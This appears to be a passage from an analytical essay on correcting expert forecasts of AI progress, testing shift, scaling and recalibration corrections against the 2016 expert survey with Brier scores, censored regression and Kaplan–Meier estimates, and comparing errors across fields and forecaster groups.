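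AI leaders' forecasts have mostly covered short periods, and missing a six-month forecast by a few months can double the wait. Their bolder claims have later deadlines. In early 2025, Amodei told the World Economic Forum that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. That forecast's deadline is still a year away.

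## Which correction fits the observed errors

Each correction rule implies a different pattern in past errors. If an additive shift is right, forecasts miss by the same number of years whether the stated wait was short or long. If time scaling is right, the error ratio (the actual wait divided by the stated median) is the same at every horizon. A log-time slope below 1 means the ratio falls as the stated wait gets longer. A recalibration map works only if PIT values follow the same distribution across groups of milestones.

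Grouped by stated wait, the dated errors point to a low slope:

| Stated median | Milestones that have arrived | Error in years | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Five AI benchmarks and revenue, 2025 | Half a year early to 5 months late | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| 3 to 7 years | Five tasks from the 2016 survey | On time to 1 year late | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| 10 years | Six tasks from the 2016 survey | 4 to 5 years early | 0.5 to 0.6 |
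| 13 to 50 years | Five forecasts about mathematics, 2016 to 2025 | 11 to 40 years early | 0.06 to 0.3 |

No shift by a fixed number of years fits all four rows. A shift of four or five years fits the ten-year tasks, but it would badly distort the forecasts of three to seven years and remove only a tenth of the largest error. No single scaling factor fits either, because the ratios differ more than twentyfold.

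The rows also differ in who made the forecasts, when, and about what. Comparing one forecaster's short and long forecasts of the same quantity reduces these differences. In August 2025 Todd forecast scores on the FrontierMath test for the end of 2026 and for 2030. AI passed the first score within about four months instead of 16, and nearly reached the second in about a quarter of the expected time. The ratios of actual to expected time are about equal, as time scaling predicts.

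A more serious problem is that the table contains only milestones that have arrived. That selection alone would produce much of the pattern.

### Levermore's test of scaling

Levermore tested scaling on all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey, including those AI had not achieved. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if AI had achieved the task and 0 if it had not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

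The survey was six and a half years old when he graded it in February 2023. But it had asked when tasks would be feasible within a year's work, so he scored the forecasts as of 5.5 years. He then repeated the calculation with every waiting time multiplied or divided by 1.2 and by 1.5:

| Waiting times | First published score | Revised score | Score with a full curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
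| Multiplied by 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| As stated | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Divided by 1.2 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Divided by 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The first column comes from *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and the second from the version Levermore revised after a reader persuaded him to change two verdicts. His revised summary gives 0.26 for the slowest version of the forecasts, but the body gives 0.27. The 0.26 is probably left over from the first summary, which appears to have swapped the figures for the slowest and fastest versions. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, he says that counting the high-school essay as achieved would raise the score of the forecasts as stated to 0.24 and the scores of both 1.5-times versions to 0.29. The forecasts as stated score best under every set of verdicts.

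The test is less informative than it looks because Levermore gave each task the highest stated probability whose date had passed, rather than drawing a curve through the forecast. A task with a 10% chance by year 5 and a 50% chance by year 10 counts as 10% at year 5.5. Dividing its waiting times by 1.5 leaves it at 10%, since the median only falls to 6.7 years. For the fifteen tasks with ten-year medians, the probability doesn't rise until the waiting times are divided by more than 1.8. Six of those tasks had arrived. A moderately faster forecast would have helped most on these six, but its score on them is the same as the original forecast's.

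Rounding also puts slower forecasts at a disadvantage. If a forecast gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within five years, multiplying its waiting times by 1.2 moves the 10% date to six years, past the cutoff. Levermore's notes describe rounding such forecasts up to 10%, but his scores for the slower versions can be reproduced only if these forecasts are counted as zero. The faster versions score 0.23 and 0.25 when recomputed from his table, better than the 0.24 and 0.29 he published.

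The last column of the table avoids rounding. It keeps his verdicts and his 5.5-year date, but runs a curve through each task's three stated points. The curve is a lognormal with a separate spread on each side of the median. The stated forecasts still do best, but by a small margin: making every wait 20% longer changes the score by less than 0.01.

Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got a score of 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest, but it was a single shuffle. He estimated that the researchers expected about nine of the 32 tasks (28%) to have arrived. Giving every task the same 28% chance scores 0.22, so the differences between the researchers' forecasts added almost nothing to their accuracy, as one would expect if the log-time slope is low.

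### Counting the tasks that have not arrived

Looking only at milestones that have arrived can mislead about forecast errors. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a late-2019 survey of AI researchers, also reanalysed the 2016 forecasts and found that two milestones had arrived by January 2022. AI won at poker in 2019, before the median forecast of mid-2021, and at a set of Atari games in March 2020, before the median forecast of late 2033. But the forecasts implied 3.92 arrivals by January 2022, so progress was, if anything, slower than forecast, though the difference was not statistically significant.

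The 2019 respondents' forecasts show the same thing. They gave a median of 2024 for the Atari milestone, which AI reached five or six months after the survey. It was the only milestone on their list that AI reached, while their curves implied 1.65 arrivals.

These medians are later than the raw 2016 medians of 3 and 10 years because Zhang and colleagues combined both forms of the question and fitted curves to the answers. The poker ratio is 1.0 with the raw median and 0.6 with theirs, so an analyst has to use one method throughout. Grading also affects the result, since neither Asterisk nor Levermore counted the Atari task as achieved.

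Early arrivals dominate any short record because late ones have not had time to happen. In December 2026, ten and a half years after the 2016 survey, a task with a stated median of 35 years can have arrived only if its error ratio is 0.30 or less. The limit is 0.21 for a 50-year median and 2.1 for a five-year median.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose distributions all have the running example's shape. The table shows the typical wait among tasks that arrive within seven years:

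| Stated median | Typical wait of arrivals | Typical error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.9 years | 0.79 |
| 10 years | 5.1 years | 0.51 |
| 35 years | 6.0 years | 0.17 |

An analyst who looked only at tasks that arrived would find a slope of about 0.37 between the five-year and ten-year tasks, although the true slope is 1. The six ten-year tasks from 2016 that arrived have a typical ratio of 0.56, slightly higher than the 0.51 here, so their ratios are not evidence that the forecasts were too late. The evidence is that six of the fifteen tasks arrived within seven years, when the stated curves implied about four.

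Right-censored regression uses both the arrival dates and the tasks still unachieved after seven years. The estimates below rely on the arrival years that Asterisk assigned and assume lognormal errors with the same spread for every task.

| Tasks used | Scaling factor, slope fixed at 1 | Log-time slope |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that had arrived by 2023 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| All 32, observed for seven years | 1.17 | 0.4 |

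An analyst who used only the resolved tasks would cut every forecast waiting time by a quarter. With the unresolved tasks included, the best single factor instead lengthens the waiting times by about a sixth.

The slope stays low, however. Its standard error is nearly 0.2 if the tasks are independent, so a slope of 1 fits the data poorly. Selection explains why the resolved cases alone would show a low slope, but not why so few of the tasks forecast to arrive soon did so. Five of the eleven tasks with medians of seven years or less had arrived within seven years, a similar share to the six of fifteen with ten-year medians.

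### Kaplan–Meier estimates of the recalibration map

For remapping, the equivalent tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to draw survival curves when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It works through the PIT values from lowest to highest. At each arrival, it multiplies the share of tasks still outstanding by the proportion of tasks under observation that did not arrive then. A task that hasn't arrived stays under observation up to the probability its forecast gave to arrival by now, and then drops out.

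After seven years, the stated curves for four of the 32 tasks had reached only 1% to 6%, so these drop out first and leave 28. One task arrived at a PIT value of 0.10, which leaves 27/28 outstanding. Three more arrived at 0.17, which multiplies that by 24/27 and gives 0.86. The corrected probability for a stated 17% is therefore 14%. Continuing in this way gives the middle column:

| Stated probability | Map from the 11 arrivals | Kaplan–Meier, after seven years | Kaplan–Meier, with two later arrivals |
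|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 4% | 10% |
| 17% | 36% | 14% | 20% |
| 24% | 55% | 21% | 27% |
| 50% | 73% | 36% | 40% |
| 64% | 100% | 60% | 62% |

The map fitted only to tasks that have arrived more than doubles a stated probability of 24%. The map that also includes unresolved tasks stays close to the stated probabilities, with some sign that arrivals near the median came later than forecast. The last column adds the two mathematics tasks, the Putnam contest and the top-journal theorem, which arrived ten years after the survey.

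The method assumes that tasks that drop out resemble those that remain, and here they don't. Above a stated probability of 26%, only tasks with medians of eight and a half years or less are still under observation. None of the eleven tasks with medians up to seven years arrived before its stated median, so their forecasts need later dates. Among the tasks with ten-year medians, 40% had arrived by the time their stated probability reached 24%, so their forecasts need earlier dates. A map fitted to both groups together is therefore wrong for each, even if it seems to show that the 2016 forecasts need no remapping.

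### Updating the estimates to December 2026

A full rescoring to December 2026 requires the current status of every task on the 2016 list. Thirteen tasks, including the two in mathematics, have known dates, but no dated list covers the other 19. Treating those 19 as last observed after seven years keeps the single factor at about 1.15 and lowers the slope to about 0.25. It also raises the spread of the log errors from 0.5 to 0.7, because the errors for the two mathematics tasks are far from the rest.

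This estimate is biased because it updates only two tasks, whose arrivals are well known, and leaves the others as they were in 2023. The factor could range from about 0.8, if all of the 19 have arrived since 2023, to about 1.6, if none has. Both extremes are unlikely, but even 0.8 implies a smaller correction than the factor of 0.7 used for the running example.

Another simple check is to count the tasks that have arrived. The researchers' curves imply that about 20 of the 32 tasks should have arrived by December 2026. If seven of the 19 have arrived, the total matches the forecast.

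The 2022 survey is less useful for choosing a correction. A year after the survey, every task with a known arrival date had arrived earlier than the respondents expected, but any task done by then had to be early because the earliest median was two years away. The number of early arrivals, nine, does count against the respondents, although AI had done three of those tasks before the survey, which shows ignorance of the field rather than bad forecasts of its progress.

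### Famous surprises

Handling unresolved tasks carefully doesn't help if an analyst chooses milestones because they were surprising. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Its examples include tasks that experts had expected to take years, such as writing a high-school history essay and answering easily searchable questions better than an expert.

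Both tasks were on the 2016 list. The essay arrived when that survey forecast, and the question answering arrived a year later than forecast. Only the 2022 respondents put them too late. Collecting the most striking error for each task makes underestimates of progress appear everywhere, because it leaves out accurate forecasts of the same task from other surveys.

A list can also be biased in the other direction. Most of the settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger were too optimistic, but in September 2026 it also listed three predictions as on track and three as pending. If only misses count at first, as they do when a bold forecast reaches its deadline, the failure rate is weak evidence of how early or late the predicted events will be.

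The timing of an assessment can introduce the same bias. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten January predictions five months before they were due. By early March, the forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too low. A burst of news about AI proving theorems prompted the early review. The news seemed to refute a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but that case was more ambiguous on closer inspection. If forecasters review their predictions after surprising news and otherwise wait for the deadline, the predictions reviewed so far will look too pessimistic for a while.

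The 2016 survey is valuable because AI Impacts fixed the list in advance. A small complete list is better for estimating a correction than a large collection of memorable cases.

### Differences by field

The single factor near 1 for the 2016 list conceals large differences between fields. After seven years, summing the probabilities from the stated curves gives the following:

| Field | Tasks | Expected arrivals | Actual arrivals |
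|---|---|---|---|
| Text, code and mathematics | 14 | 4.7 | 7 |
| Images, sound and virtual physics | 8 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Games | 7 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |

Text and code tasks arrived sooner than forecast and game tasks much later, which matches Levermore's reading. If the tasks were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see at most one arrival in games about once in 500 tries. But the grouping is somewhat arbitrary (explaining a game's moves counts as text here), and looking for patterns after seeing the results will always turn up some.

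Lack of effort probably explains part of the delay in games. Levermore thought that if leading laboratories had tried for a year, they would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of four unfinished tasks: Angry Birds, quick learning of Atari games, Go with limited practice, and folding laundry. The survey's questions were about feasibility, so its forecasts may have been right about what was possible and wrong only as predictions of what laboratories would attempt.

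A task's field also helps explain the low slope. The short-dated tasks include poker, StarCraft, Angry Birds and an Atari task, while four of the six ten-year tasks that arrived involve text or code. An analyst could easily mistake a difference between games and language for a difference between short and long forecasts.

The slope is still low within text and code. All seven arrivals there came five to seven years after the survey, although their stated medians ranged from five to ten. Five of the seven came in 2022. Researchers had ranked these tasks by difficulty, but large language models made most of them possible at about the same time. The slope may therefore reflect one wave of progress rather than a general tendency to overstate long waits.

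In the later record, the five mathematics forecasts in the longest-horizon row of the opening table have ratios of 0.3 or less, while the five benchmark forecasts for 2025 average 0.87 on a log scale. But the mathematics forecasts also had the longest horizons, and FrontierMath, the only mathematics benchmark, had a ratio of 0.99 over one year. No comparably long forecasts about robotics or games have resolved, so the record can't separate the effect of mathematics from the effect of a long horizon.

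The four 2016 tasks with medians of 20 years or more roughly show how surprising progress in mathematics was. Their forecast curves implied about 0.4 expected arrivals by December 2026, but at least two have arrived. If the tasks were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see two or more arrivals about 4% of the time. The chance is higher when tasks depend on the same ability, as these two do.

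Open Philanthropy found that the errors in Metaculus forecasts of benchmarks differed significantly from those in forecasts of computing and publications, while the difference from economic measures was less certain. In the survey for 2025, Epoch AI reports that forecasters had mixed results predicting OpenAI's ratings of its models' risks. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and all three rose. Many forecasters argued, apparently correctly, that models would struggle to devise truly new CBRN threats, but they also didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help, which was wrong.

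A separate factor for each field would fit past errors better, but it would rest on very few cases. The 2016 list has no robotics arrivals. An analyst can reasonably refuse to apply a correction from mathematics to a forecast about household robots, even without knowing the right correction for robots.

### Differences between forecasters

Forecasters' errors differ in direction as well as size. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the AI results less than half the probability that experts did, so a map that corrected the superforecasters' forecasts would move the experts' forecasts too far.

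These rankings don't seem to be stable. Superforecasters expected the slowest progress in 2022, but in the spring 2026 panel they expected faster progress than experts on METR's measure of coding task length. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If a correction based on the 2022 ranking brought superforecasters' dates forward the most, it would widen that gap.

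The same panel shows why short forecasts may be a poor guide to correcting long ones. For the end of 2026, the three groups gave almost identical medians of 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April, so all three forecasts were out of date almost at once. A correction factor estimated from them would be about the same for each group. It would shorten each group's wait for eight-hour tasks by about the same proportion, so we could not use it to decide whether 2028 or 2037 was the better starting point.

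People who expect advanced AI soon don't necessarily forecast the near future better. In the survey for 2025, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 forecast slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups were unusually bullish compared with the wider field, so this comparison doesn't cover most sceptics.

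The factor for a single forecast can change within a year. For *AI 2027*, it fell from about 1.5 in Lifland and Kokotajlo's February grading to about 0.8 in Lifland and colleagues' November estimate. The two figures use different measures, but by the November measure, an analyst still applying the February factor would have been correcting in the wrong direction.

### How precisely 32 tasks measure a factor

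Suppose an analyst had the final error ratio for all 32 tasks from 2016, with no unresolved cases and no disputes about dates. If the log errors have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent, their mean has a standard error of

1/√32 = 0.18.

The range within two standard errors is 0.71 to 1.41 times the estimated factor. An estimate of 0.7 would therefore be compatible with corrections ranging from halving the waiting times to leaving them almost unchanged.

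The errors are not independent, because the same advances bring many milestones forward. With a correlation of ρ between every pair of tasks, n tasks provide as much information about the average as

n / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ )

independent ones. For 32 tasks and a correlation of 0.5 this is 1.9. The range widens to between about a quarter and four times the estimate, which includes every single factor anyone has seriously proposed.

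Adding more tasks of the same kind barely helps. If the correlation between tasks is 0.5, the effective number of independent tasks can never exceed 2, however many are added. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 32 tasks to about eight and gives a range of roughly half to twice the estimate.

The true correlation is unknown, and one wave of language models is not enough to estimate it. The observed spread of log errors is also smaller than 1, about 0.5 after seven years, which narrows the range. For the factor of 1.17 from all 32 tasks, independence would give a range of 0.93 to 1.48, while a correlation of 0.5 would give about 0.6 to 2.4. The evidence against shortening forecasts is therefore much weaker than the first range suggests. The low slope is also weaker evidence than its small standard error suggests, because that standard error assumed independence too.

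Measurements of AI progress have a similar problem, because results that share tasks and methods can all repeat the same error. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 71 quantitative results and found that 52 came from a single METR programme. The 71 results were as concentrated as if they had come from 1.85 equally represented sources. This figure measures dependence on sources, not correlation between forecast errors.

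Changes in the measure add to the uncertainty. Costa compared seven AI systems on the old and new versions of METR's task-length measure. The slope between the two on a log scale was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so the new version did more than multiply every result by a constant. If a forecaster used the old version and an analyst resolves the forecast with the new one, part of the error may come from the change of scale. With seven systems, the comparison could reliably detect only a departure of about 25% from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems. An analyst estimating the log-time slope from milestones has similarly little data, and the longest waits have not ended.
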